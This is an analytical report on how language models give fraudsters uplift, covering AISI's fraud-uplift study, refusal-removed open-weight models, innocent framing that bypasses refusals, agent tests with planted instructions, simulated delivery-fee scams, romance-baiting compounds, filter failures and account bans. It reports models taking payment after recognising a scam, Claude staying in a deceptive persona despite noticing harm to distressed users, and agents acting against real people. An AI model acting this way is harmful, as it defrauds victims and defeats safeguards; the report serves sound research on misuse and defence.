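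The six stages leave out much of what a criminologist would include in a script. The researchers based their risk model on section 2 of Britain's Fraud Act 2006, which covers fraud by false representation. A person commits that offence by dishonestly making a false statement for gain, even if the victim never pays. This may be why none of the six stages is specifically about receiving the money, which takes up several stages of the Dutch phishing script.

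### How much help the models gave

Most answers were of little use, with 88.5 percent scoring 1 or 2 on actionability and 67.5 percent scoring 1 or 2 on information access. Only 5.6 percent scored 4 or more on actionability, and 7.5 percent did on information access.

Two of the fourteen were open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove their refusals: a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and a version of Mistral Small. Their answers scored 4 or more on actionability 22.5 percent of the time and on information access 10.7 percent of the time. Traces of the original safety training remained. When asked for help with dating profiles for a romance scam, one of the two advised the user to be honest and not to adopt a fake persona, though its answer still scored 4 for actionability.

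The overall percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. More than half of the settings they tested were versions of Anthropic's Claude, because they ran most of the Claude models at several reasoning limits. For innocently framed requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average actionability, 1.45, and the altered Llama had the highest, 3.26. A fraud group can choose its model, so if it can download the altered Llama, 3.26 is a better guide to the help available to it than an average over fourteen models. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that even the most helpful models rarely got above level 2.

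### Framing, and the difference between technical and social requests

Every model gave more help when the request was framed innocently. On average, this framing raised actionability by 0.86 points and information access by 1.20. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 on actionability when the criminal purpose was plain and 2.03 when it was not. The type of offender made little difference. The researchers conclude that the models responded to what someone asked for rather than to how skilled that person seemed.

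The simple jailbreaks had no measurable effect, but this is weak evidence that the models would resist a serious attempt. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that for every system they tested, the institute's experts had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of malicious request. The best defences were against biological misuse, where the time an expert needed to find such a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to bypass. AISI suggests that developers can more easily defend a category that has few legitimate uses, and the skills involved in fraud have many legitimate uses.

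CEO impersonation drew the most help overall, followed by romance scams and then identity theft. The order is the same when the criminal purpose was plain:

| Crime and framing | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| CEO impersonation, criminal purpose plain | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Romance scam, criminal purpose plain | 1.46 | 1.35 |
| Identity theft, criminal purpose plain | 1.17 | 1.25 |
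| Identity theft, innocent framing | 1.89 | 2.39 |

Identity theft had the largest gap between framings, though its gaps of 0.72 and 1.14 points are below the study-wide averages, presumably because the two calculations weight the models differently. The identity-theft prompts were more technical than the others. The models refused nearly all openly criminal requests about security weaknesses, which are easy to recognise. They often answered the same requests when these were worded innocently and resembled a security professional's everyday work.

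Requests about influencing people have no such clear boundary. Salespeople, novelists and lonely people all want help with persuasive or affectionate messages, so a stated criminal purpose makes less difference to how a request looks. The models also refused most of the openly criminal social requests, but they answered a few more of them, and innocent framing raised the scores by less. The marking scheme may also have contributed to this smaller increase, because advice on gaining someone's trust is easy to find online and even a full answer might score no higher than 2 for information access.

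Raising a model's refusal rate on openly criminal social requests might therefore make little difference to an offender, who can ask for the same message without mentioning a crime. Refusing technical requests at least forces the offender to hide their purpose, though the scores for identity theft suggest that hiding it often works.

### Safeguards or capability?

AISI's summary concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk." Safety alignment here means training a model to refuse harmful requests. If the conclusion is right, governments should worry more about models that lack safeguards than about the most capable models.

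The researchers fitted a regression to estimate how much each factor shifted the scores. For actionability, the gap was 4.82 between the most and least helpful models, 2.86 between the two framings, 1.92 between crimes and 0.35 between types of offender. These figures are in log-odds, so only their relative sizes matter here. Larger and newer models did not score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less help than the older Sonnet 4, and a model with only eight billion parameters had the highest actionability score.

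However, models also differ in other ways, including what they know, and the regression cannot separate those differences from their safeguards. The cleanest test would compare a model with an otherwise identical copy whose refusals had been removed, but the study has no such pair. It includes the altered Llama but not the original. The closest match is between two releases of Mistral Small, one altered and one not, with version numbers that date them to January and June 2025.

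The case for safeguards is also weaker on information access, where the gap between framings (3.00) was as large as the gap between models (2.98). Mistral Medium had the highest average for innocently framed requests (3.11), although its refusals had not been removed. The altered Llama averaged 2.85. Removing a small model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge, so a more capable model that answers the request can be more informative.

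AISI's summary also attributes the high-scoring answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the study's percentages. If all fourteen models had supplied equal numbers of answers, the two altered ones would have supplied a seventh of the total and accounted for only about 1.5 of the 7.5 percentage points of high scores on information access (10.7 ÷ 7), and 3.2 of the 5.6 points on actionability (22.5 ÷ 7). Their real share was probably lower, because the researchers ran them at fewer settings. Ordinary open-weight models that seldom refuse may account for some of the remaining high scores.

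Six of the models can reason at length before answering. Their answers gave more help when they followed longer reasoning, with regression coefficients of 0.60 for actionability and 0.57 for information access. The researchers could not convert these coefficients into probabilities because developers specify reasoning in different ways. AISI's summary still lists extended reasoning among the capabilities that showed no upward trend. Both findings can be true, because the reasoning models as a group gave only modest help compared with the others, while each of them gave more when it reasoned for longer.

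It isn't clear that the reasoning caused the extra help. Longer reasoning might give a model more chances to find a justification for answering. Or the models might have reasoned for longer because a detailed answer takes more working out than a refusal. When the researchers sent one request to the same model more than once, it refused in one run, after noting that the conversation so far pointed to malicious intent. In another run it supplied technical details and remarked that they had both good and bad uses. The researchers ran most of the Claude models with reasoning switched off and with three different reasoning limits, so their data could help settle the question.

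The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some independent support for the importance of safeguards. In a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. This is good evidence that capable models do not become safe automatically, but a capable model without safeguards could still be more dangerous than a weak one.

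A more defensible conclusion is that safeguards largely determined whether a model answered, while capability affected how good the answer was. This distinction matters more as open-weight models improve. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that removing such a model's refusals takes few resources. In a July 2026 post, AISI put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyberattack tasks. A current open-weight model with its refusals removed would very probably be more useful to a fraudster than the altered Llama, which is based on a 2024 model.

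### What the scores cannot show

The study's most serious gap for crime script analysis is that it reports no scores by stage. The regression has terms for the model, crime, offender, framing and jailbreak, but none for the stage, and the appendices add no breakdown. A model that averages 1.5 across the six stages might have scored 1 at five stages and 4 at the sixth, or between 1 and 2 at all of them. An offender stuck at the sixth stage would get real help in the first case, but no offender would get much in the second.

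The study does not show whether the models helped most with planning, which an offender may do only once, or with engagement, which has to be repeated for each victim. Nor does it show whether refusals were concentrated at a stage the offender could not avoid or at stages where the offender had other options. The researchers must have recorded which prompt produced each answer, so they could probably publish a breakdown by stage. Few others could produce one, because AISI offers the prompts, marking scheme and code only to verified researchers, a sensible restriction given what they contain. *Our Research Agenda* had listed breaking crimes down into "load bearing activities" as a goal.

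The scores also have no measured baseline. The information-access scale compares an answer with a web search, but nobody carried out the searches. The experts estimated what a search would find, which the researchers name as a limitation. If the experts overestimated how easily a novice finds the information, the scores are too low.

*Our Research Agenda* planned to compare the models' help with what people could achieve using internet search, but the published study has no human comparison group. AISI has run such comparisons in biology, where people without a scientific background who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also checked selected protocols in a laboratory. The fraud study did not check whether an answer that scored 5 would work better on a victim than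 one that scored 2. Nobody outside the project received the models' output, whereas people did in Heiding and Lermen's phishing study.

The choice of tasks also limits the test. It covers only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images and video, and it leaves out document forgery, which the researchers say accounts for 30 percent of false applications for bank accounts. AISI has since started research on voices. Its *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs*, from February 2026, announces work on how well people can tell AI from humans in live conversation and how a speaker's perceived identity affects trust. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* extends this partnership and mentions controlled studies of whether people can detect artificial voices.

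The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test could not reproduce an offender who changes approach after a poor answer. The models are out of date, since the newest Claude in the study was Sonnet 4.5 and other researchers were testing Sonnet 5.5 by November 2026. Scores for particular models are mostly of historical interest, but the effect of framing may still hold in newer models because it appeared in every model tested.

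### From giving advice to doing the work

In all 20,088 evaluations, a model only answered questions, so an offender would still have to carry out the crime. An agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, could do part of the crime itself. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) named agents as one of its three main concerns about crime because they might sustain large-scale offending without human oversight. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 contains no follow-up to the fraud study, and most of its published tests of agents' dangerous capabilities concern cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents in one of those tests, held in July, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which is also relevant to fraud.

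The institute took part in an international exercise that tested agents on fraud, though Singapore led that strand. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 79 fraud tasks, most of them taken from existing tests, in nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions had no effect outside the test. The team rewrote some of the older questions about how to do something as instructions to do it, which in effect made them tests of the work a model does rather than the information it gives.

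Some of these tasks came from a malicious user. In others the user was innocent, but a file the agent opened contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a third party. When the user was malicious, the agent passed only if it refused without completing any part of the task. The main purpose of the exercise was to improve testing methods. Its pass rate measures how often an agent behaves safely, which is useful to a developer, but includes no comparison with what an offender could do without the agent.

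In November, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) went further by following simulated frauds through to the payment. Megan Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, used an ordinary instruction, with no jailbreak, to ask ten current models to play the seller in a common marketplace scam. The seller advertises a free item, charges a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to wary.

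Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61 percent) ended with the buyer paying in advance. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, while Kimi K3 received payment in 99 of 120. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, and the fee was $35 or $70. These rates do not predict how people would respond, because the buyers were models, their instructions mentioned a simulation, and a model that is easily persuaded as a buyer raises its own success rate as a seller.

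Squire's results support AISI's emphasis on safeguards, at least for this one stage. Any current model can easily hold a short conversation about garden furniture, so the difference between 0 and 99 payments mostly reflects what the models were willing to do. The seller showed signs of recognising the scam in 472 conversations and still took the money in 133 of them, often after reasoning that its own intentions were honest.

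Refusals were also a poor measure of how well the buyer was protected. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only three times in 120 conversations, but in 88 it agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay anything until delivery. Counting only refusals would make it look about as unsafe as models that nearly always took the money. AISI's scales, which rate how useful an answer is, would reflect this difference better, but they don't measure what a victim loses.

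Squire's work makes AISI's low scores less reassuring. Someone running a delivery-fee scam hardly needs advice on how it works, so they lose very little if a model offers nothing beyond a web search. But a model that will talk to every buyer for a few cents replaces the most time-consuming part of the job. AISI's test captures little of this because it scores each answer once, while the scammer saves time by having the model repeat the conversation with many buyers. Squire's test covers only the conversation, and a working scam would also need a marketplace account that survives moderation.

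## Romance-baiting scams run from compounds

Romance baiting takes much longer than a marketplace scam, which needs only one short conversation with each buyer. The offender poses as a friend or lover for weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. Organised groups run much of this fraud from compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and many of the people who type the messages are victims of human trafficking. The fraud is more commonly called "pig butchering", but some researchers avoid that name because it demeans the people defrauded.

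Much of the work in these scams is conversation, so labour uplift should be larger than in most crimes. The evidence is also unusually varied. Researchers have interviewed people from the compounds and run an experiment on trust, and AI companies have described groups they banned.

### Two versions of the script

*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines the findings of 50 studies into a nine-stage script of online romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler, three-stage script for the compounds. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. In the Line, they build trust with the rest. In the Sinker, senior staff introduce the victim to the fake platform, show early profits and press for larger sums until the victim runs out of money or leaves. The last column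 of the table shows roughly how the stages of the two scripts correspond.

| Stage | What the offender does | Three-stage version |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Joins a group, trains, invents a persona and builds a profile | Outside it |
| Target selection | Picks individuals, contacts people in bulk or uses lists of past victims | Hook |
| First contact | Approaches the target through a dating app, social media, email or a game | Hook |
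| Move to a private channel | Takes the conversation away from the platform's monitoring | Hook |
| Grooming | Builds affection, routine and dependence, and isolates the victim | Line |
| Request for money | Asks for help or proposes an investment, often starting small | Sinker |
| Payment | Receives the money and launders it | Sinker |
| Squeeze | Blackmails or threatens a victim who has stopped paying | Outside it |
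| Aftermath | Disappears, or approaches the victim again under another pretext | Outside it |

Offenders skip some of these stages and repeat others. When a victim questions a request for money, the offender often goes back to grooming. A victim who has paid everything may later hear from a supposed lawyer who offers to recover the losses for a fee.

Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan had to rely mostly on victims, investigators and court records. They compared ten earlier models of the process, none of which used information directly from offenders, and nobody has yet tested the combined script against new cases. Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah (2026), in *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways*, partly fill the gap in offender information with court files and interviews with active and former offenders in Ghana. West African offenders mostly work independently,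 with little sign of coercion. Those in the study commonly stopped offending because of police pressure, falling returns or a crisis of conscience.

A trafficked worker cannot quit for any of those reasons. A measure that makes romance fraud less profitable might lead an independent offender to stop, but in a compound it has to persuade the bosses.

### Who does the work

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, made up 115 of them, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field. They reconstructed the organisation of one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 staff, from insiders' accounts, floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing data that the division's personnel department confirmed.

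In that division, 87 percent of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 13 percent handled the Sinker, along with management, money laundering and technical systems. Other divisions may have different proportions, but they generally seem to separate these roles. Systematic hand-offs came up in 127 of the 145 interviews, and insiders consistently described extraction as a job for senior specialists. Extraction is brief and requires improvisation when a victim resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of grooming.

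The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, improve the tone of drafts, and write replies based on the conversation so far, then copied the replies into the chat. Fewer than 35 percent described anything closer to automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a compound where a model handled the whole Line.

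A result of 34 out of 34 is striking, but these people were not a random sample of compound workers, and the result does not show how much of the work the model did. Other testimony is consistent with it. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes how Okindo, a former compound worker, posed as a wealthy investor to American estate agents. Okindo called ChatGPT the most-used AI tool for the job. The bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money, and every worker had to keep at least ten conversations going.

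### Why trafficked labour was still cheaper

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to replacing the workers altogether with language models, which might otherwise be expected if the work is mostly scripted text. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a developer for each use of its model. The paper gives no figures, but its description of the compounds suggests why the labour was cheaper.

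In 2025, the cheapest way to run these scams was probably to have coerced workers use a chatbot. Syndicates hold workers through debt and violence instead of paying competitive wages. They charge inflated prices for food and lodging, and billed one insider for "breathing seaside air." Playbooks and ready-made dialogue let new workers start without experience. An automated system costs money for every reply and usually has to reprocess some of the earlier conversation each time, which adds up over a relationship that lasts weeks. A worker who pastes messages into an ordinary ChatGPT account avoids most of this expense.

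METR's estimate that AI cost a thirtieth as much as human labour doesn't contradict this if METR compared AI with people earning a normal wage, because a trafficked worker may earn close to nothing.

However, the comparison changes if it includes the compound. A syndicate also pays for recruitment, dormitories, guards and the protection of local officials, and it risks losing everything in a raid. Gressel and colleagues call the labour model expensive. A group that already has a compound need only consider the cost of one more worker, which is low. A group starting from nothing would have to pay for the whole compound, so new groups may automate before established ones do.

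Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to push syndicates towards automation, because automated scams don't need a compound that police can raid. So far there is more evidence of syndicates relocating than automating. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE, reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025.

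### What faster conversation is worth

The 87 percent can go into the throughput formula from the earlier worked example, if we assume that a share of the staff is the same as a share of the working hours. When a model makes the Hook and the Line s times faster, output as a multiple of the old level is

1 / (0.13 + 0.87/s).

Making conversation twice as fast raises output to 1.77 times the original level. If conversation took no time, output would be 7.7 times the original level. A substitute that made conversation only 1.5 times as fast would raise output to 1.41 times the original level. If the better model refused and the group had to use the substitute, the group would therefore lose output equal to about 36% of the original level, which is less than half of what the better model had added.

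These figures assume that the division can move people wherever they are needed. A staff of 300 starts with 261 people in conversation and 39 in other jobs. To reach 1.77 times the output with the same 300, the division would need about 231 in conversation and 69 in other jobs. It would have to find 30 more people for extraction, laundering and management, jobs that syndicates reserve for people they trust. In the short run, senior staff are probably the bottleneck, and they would not have time to take money from many of the extra victims.

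The estimate could also be too low, because some of the 13 percent, such as the technical team, may be able to support twice as many frauds without growing.

Testimony about individual workers gives a rough idea of the speed-up. Gressel and colleagues describe workers managing dozens of conversations at once. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, told the Associated Press that he chatted with more than 100 people at a time through software built on American models. Together, these accounts might suggest at least a twofold speed-up, but they come from different compounds. Records Koorimannil smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, in at least 17 countries. Most of these targets can have received only a few messages each, so this figure is better evidence about the Hook than about the Line.

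### An experiment on trust

Faster conversation helps a syndicate only if victims still come to trust the person they think they are talking to. Gressel and colleagues tested this with volunteers, who each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed that they were in a study of online relationships and that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that combined commercial language models with software to manage its memory and timing. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on real scam playbooks, with the romance removed, and the volunteers were to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each.

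On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers then answered questionnaires about trust before learning that one partner was a machine.

The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partners. The difference was statistically significant for the overall score (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). The agent also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online communication, but those differences were not significant. The agent persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers to install the app, compared with 18 percent for the human partners.

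The analysis covers only 22 people, so those percentages presumably mean that ten complied with the agent and four with the human partner. The evidence is weaker for compliance than for trust. Every volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many agreed to both, which the paper does not report. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four who complied with the human partner also complied with the agent, and p = 0.18 if none did.

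The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona had helped improve and had mentioned two days earlier. People may be more willing to try something a friend has worked on, or they may prefer productivity apps. The experiment can't separate either effect from that of the agent.

Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew, citing reasons such as lack of time or interest. Everyone who stayed chatted with both partners, so this probably did not cause the difference between the partners. But the withdrawals make the results harder to generalise, because those who stayed may have been the people who most enjoyed chatting to strangers.

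The choice of human partners matters more, because they came from the lead researcher's university and had only six hours of training. A worker who has spent months in a compound, under quotas and the threat of beatings, may be much better at gaining trust. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the agent outperformed the partners they trained. Volunteers sent the agent between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages, which suggests that much of its advantage came from constant attention. A syndicate would value that as much as eloquence, since a worker with dozens of victims cannot be attentive to all of them.

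Two features of the set-up made trust easier to win than it would be in a scam. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had some reason to think that an app the partners recommended was safe. Most targets of a scam ignore the first message, but the volunteers couldn't because they had been told to chat every day. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the Line over one week but almost no evidence about the Hook. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

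Some volunteers suspected the agent during the week, but nearly all of them accepted its denials. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that the differences were easy to notice once people had a reason to compare. If so, a warning early in a relationship might help more than the volunteers' trust suggests.

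The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Newer models are probably better at long conversations, so the study's age is little reason to discount its result.

### Why filters missed the conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that developers can use to catch harmful text: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons they did not send real victims' messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations covering the Hook and the Line, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three specialists in romance baiting checked 40 percent of them. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

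| Type of conversation (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers report that the filters correctly detected none of the romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent of them, but the researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, the filter had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

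These filters judge messages largely by their content, and in the first two stages the content is innocent, such as asking about someone's day, admiring their work or hoping to meet. The crime is saying these things under a false identity in order to rob the person later, and neither the identity nor the purpose appears in the message. Tax scams put their threats and demands for payment in the text, and Llama Guard caught nearly all of them. The other two filters look mainly for abusive language, so they missed every kind of scam.

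The test was hard for the filters because the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, and a model trained to avoid harmful text had written them. Real conversations may contain more for a filter to catch. But compounds hand conversations over to senior staff at about the time they ask for money, so a developer whose model is used only in the Line, the stage before that request, may never process it.

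Stricter filters would affect many innocent people, including couples who live apart. They could also affect the people scammers target. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them, and many paste in the suspicious message to check it. Detectors that consider a whole conversation are more promising, and a later section covers them.

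### Labour without new information

AISI's test mainly measured information uplift, so its low scores are compatible with the daily use of ChatGPT in compounds. A compound already has playbooks, trainers and managers who know the crime thoroughly. It needs thousands of fluent replies a day, in languages its workers may not speak. A worker who cannot write Arabic needs help to send a compliment in it, even though the translation contains no new information.

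Models also supply some information. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that her persona worked in the beauty industry partly because most men would not ask for details. With a model, scammers are less limited to such personas. In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the non-profit C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) examined translation software that scammers in Southeast Asia had used. The software included a role-playing chatbot, based on GPT-4, to which users could add knowledge of a particular industry. Di Girolamo infers that workers with little education could use it to pose as technical professionals. Even here, the worker needs new answers for each victim, so most of the benefit comes from having the model do this work repeatedly.

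### Which stages the models served

Company investigations show offenders using models in more stages of the scam than the interviews do. The main limitation of these investigations is that a developer sees only what offenders typed into its own product, and the sums of money reported usually come from the offenders' unverified claims.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. In the preparation stage, its members used ChatGPT to create fake dating profiles and investment experts, and to produce images of forged passports and legal notices. They also used it to recruit and control coerced workers, by writing job advertisements that promised flights and meals and by keeping records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations with ChatGPT mentioned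 escape attempts.

To make first contact, members of a network that OpenAI exposed in early 2025 used ChatGPT to write comments under strangers' posts, often about golf. One comment appeared under a post more than a month old, so the targeting was not always careful.

The most automated of OpenAI's cases is "Date Bait", described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A group probably based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Paid advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human workers and automated replies continued the conversation. A human "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks. Finally, the group invented further fees to obtain one last large payment, then blocked the victim.

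This case closely follows the three-stage script, including the hand-over, but it modifies one of Gressel and colleagues' conclusions. People still handled extraction, as their insiders had said, but they used a model too. ChatGPT also produced daily reports that listed each victim and the final payment the group hoped to take. Ranking victims this way lets a group assign its few senior staff to the richest ones.

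OpenAI thinks the advertisements were a main reason people engaged with the scam in this case. If so, losing its advertising accounts would have hurt the group more than losing access to the chatbot. From its messages, the group appears to have dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and taken thousands of dollars a day.

Another Cambodian group in the same report targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms and the FBI's complaint centre, and offered to recover the money. The group used ChatGPT most often for translation.

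Some offenders reach the models through products that other people build. Anthropic (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that its sellers marketed for romance scams. It offered several companies' models and recommended Claude for its emotional intelligence. One software package that Di Girolamo examined gathered accounts on 15 messaging platforms into a single screen, generated automatic replies and let one scammer pass a victim to another. A related tool monitored employees' screens and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. According to the Associated Press, scammers who bought the tools it investigated with C4ADS took in tens of millions of dollars, though nobody knows how much they would have taken without the tools.

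### A version that needs no closer

Offenders can redesign the crime around a model, as the dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 report show. A Chinese app studio with no reported link to a compound built more than 20 apps whose advertising promised real people, but about three quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people.

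Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages in that fortnight, or nearly 170,000 a day. If one person could send a message a minute for twelve hours a day, which is only a guess, the same traffic would take about 234 people, close to the 261 who handled conversations in the Myanmar division.

The studio still hired people to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls and follow users on social media. These workers made the app look authentic, and another company's model suggested their replies.

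The studio had also changed how it took the money. Users had a quota of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins. The victim therefore paid a little at a time during the conversation, and the studio didn't need a senior specialist to persuade anyone to invest. In the compounds' script, the people who handle extraction limit what faster conversation can achieve. The studio hardly faced that limit, although it still had to get its apps into the app stores and process payments. Each victim probably loses much less than in romance baiting, where losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

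Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges. In a few cases, including some where a user disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it stayed in character anyway. Better judgement about individual messages would probably have helped in those few cases but not in most of the others.

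### Tips, bans and returns

Investigators found several of these operations with outside help. OpenAI investigated the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, where targets receive the messages and can report them. It then examined the accounts' ChatGPT activity, banned the accounts, and passed information to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic found the Telegram bot through a tip from an independent researcher. In another case, scammers texted an OpenAI investigator.

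Using ChatGPT for office work can also expose a scam group. Some members of the Date Bait network asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", and a record of workers' fines and escape attempts is much easier to recognise as scam activity than a love message. OpenAI does not disclose which signals led it to which accounts. But investigators can look at everything an account does and at information from other companies, whereas the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested checked one message at a time.

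OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often respond to disruption by trying to restart with some changes. When WhatsApp banned the investment groups of one Cambodian operation, its members used ChatGPT to write messages blaming a competitor for false reports, which helped them keep the victims they had already persuaded. In the Poipet case, OpenAI says it took steps to make it harder for the network to regain access, but it doesn't describe those steps or report how many times the network tried again.

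Anthropic banned the dating-app studio's accounts, including many throwaway ones, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The studio had bought much of its access through resellers who rotate accounts, so a ban on any one account would have disrupted it little. In a case unrelated to scams, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported that the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

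The syndicates' fear of surveillance may make a coordinated ban more effective. Insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study had strict instructions not to use Chinese models, in case the government was watching. If American companies all banned the same group, it would lose the models it preferred and have to overcome its fear of using Chinese ones. The effect may not last, because a group can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its messages to the developer.

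None of the companies reports how long a banned group was out of action or whether its victims lost less money in the meantime. Nobody can therefore say whether a typical ban delays a compound by an afternoon or a month. A delay is likely to matter most during the Line, when a victim who hears nothing for several days may begin to have doubts. But workers who lose ChatGPT can still write messages themselves or use a translation program, so contact may not stop.

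A ban on a software supplier could affect many compounds at once. Di Girolamo describes how one such supplier, 007TG, closed in December 2025. The company blamed hackers, though it closed during wider trouble in the Telegram markets that serve the scam industry. Web pages that had advertised its products then sent visitors to another tool, whose website the Chinese authorities had seized.

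## Phishing and the impersonation of executives

Employees are used to doing what their boss asks, so a fraudster who poses as a company's chief executive doesn't need weeks of affectionate conversation. Most of the work is choosing a company, learning enough about it and writing a believable first message. The rest may take an afternoon. Language models are good at research and writing, so they should be useful for this crime. Experiments partly confirm this, but nearly all stop when someone clicks a link, well before anyone loses money.

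### The script up to payment

The Fraud Helpdesk, a Dutch non-profit, registers frauds that businesses report to it. Its 2016 records show how three types of fraud worked before offenders had language models. The figures below come from a random sample of 100 cases of each type.

| | CEO fraud | Fraudulent contract | Ghost invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Extensive, since the offender has to pass for the chief executive | Minimal | Minimal |
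| First contact | Email to an employee in finance | Usually a phone call offering advertising | Invented or altered invoice, sent by post |
| Follow-up | More emails urging a quick transfer | A series of invoices, sometimes a debt collector | None |
| Median sum requested | €91,147 | €361 | €175 |
| Businesses that paid | 11% | 8% | 7% |

The differences in the last row are too small to be statistically significant. The extra research and emails in CEO fraud seem to have brought offenders larger sums, but not a better chance of payment.

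Even the more elaborate exchanges were short. In a single afternoon, one offender and the director of a Dutch branch exchanged 19 emails about a transfer of roughly €400,000. In March 2018 the cinema company Pathé lost €19.2 million over 20 days, after at least 22 emails.

The records also show how employees recognised CEO frauds. In 27 cases the employee thought the amount was absurd. Four employees noticed something odd about the email or the contact, three realised that the sender didn't know the company's rules, two spotted a wrong address, and two phoned the chief executive. A model would help with the wording, particularly as many of the emails were in English and at least one was in poor Dutch. It would help less with a wrong address or an employee who phones the chief executive, but better research might make the amount more plausible.

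A language model also does not provide a bank account to receive the money. Only 1.4 percent of the CEO frauds used a Dutch account, and opening a foreign one can require documents or an accomplice.

### Early experiments with the first message

In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared automated messages with the work of human experts. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The volunteers learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

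| Message | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

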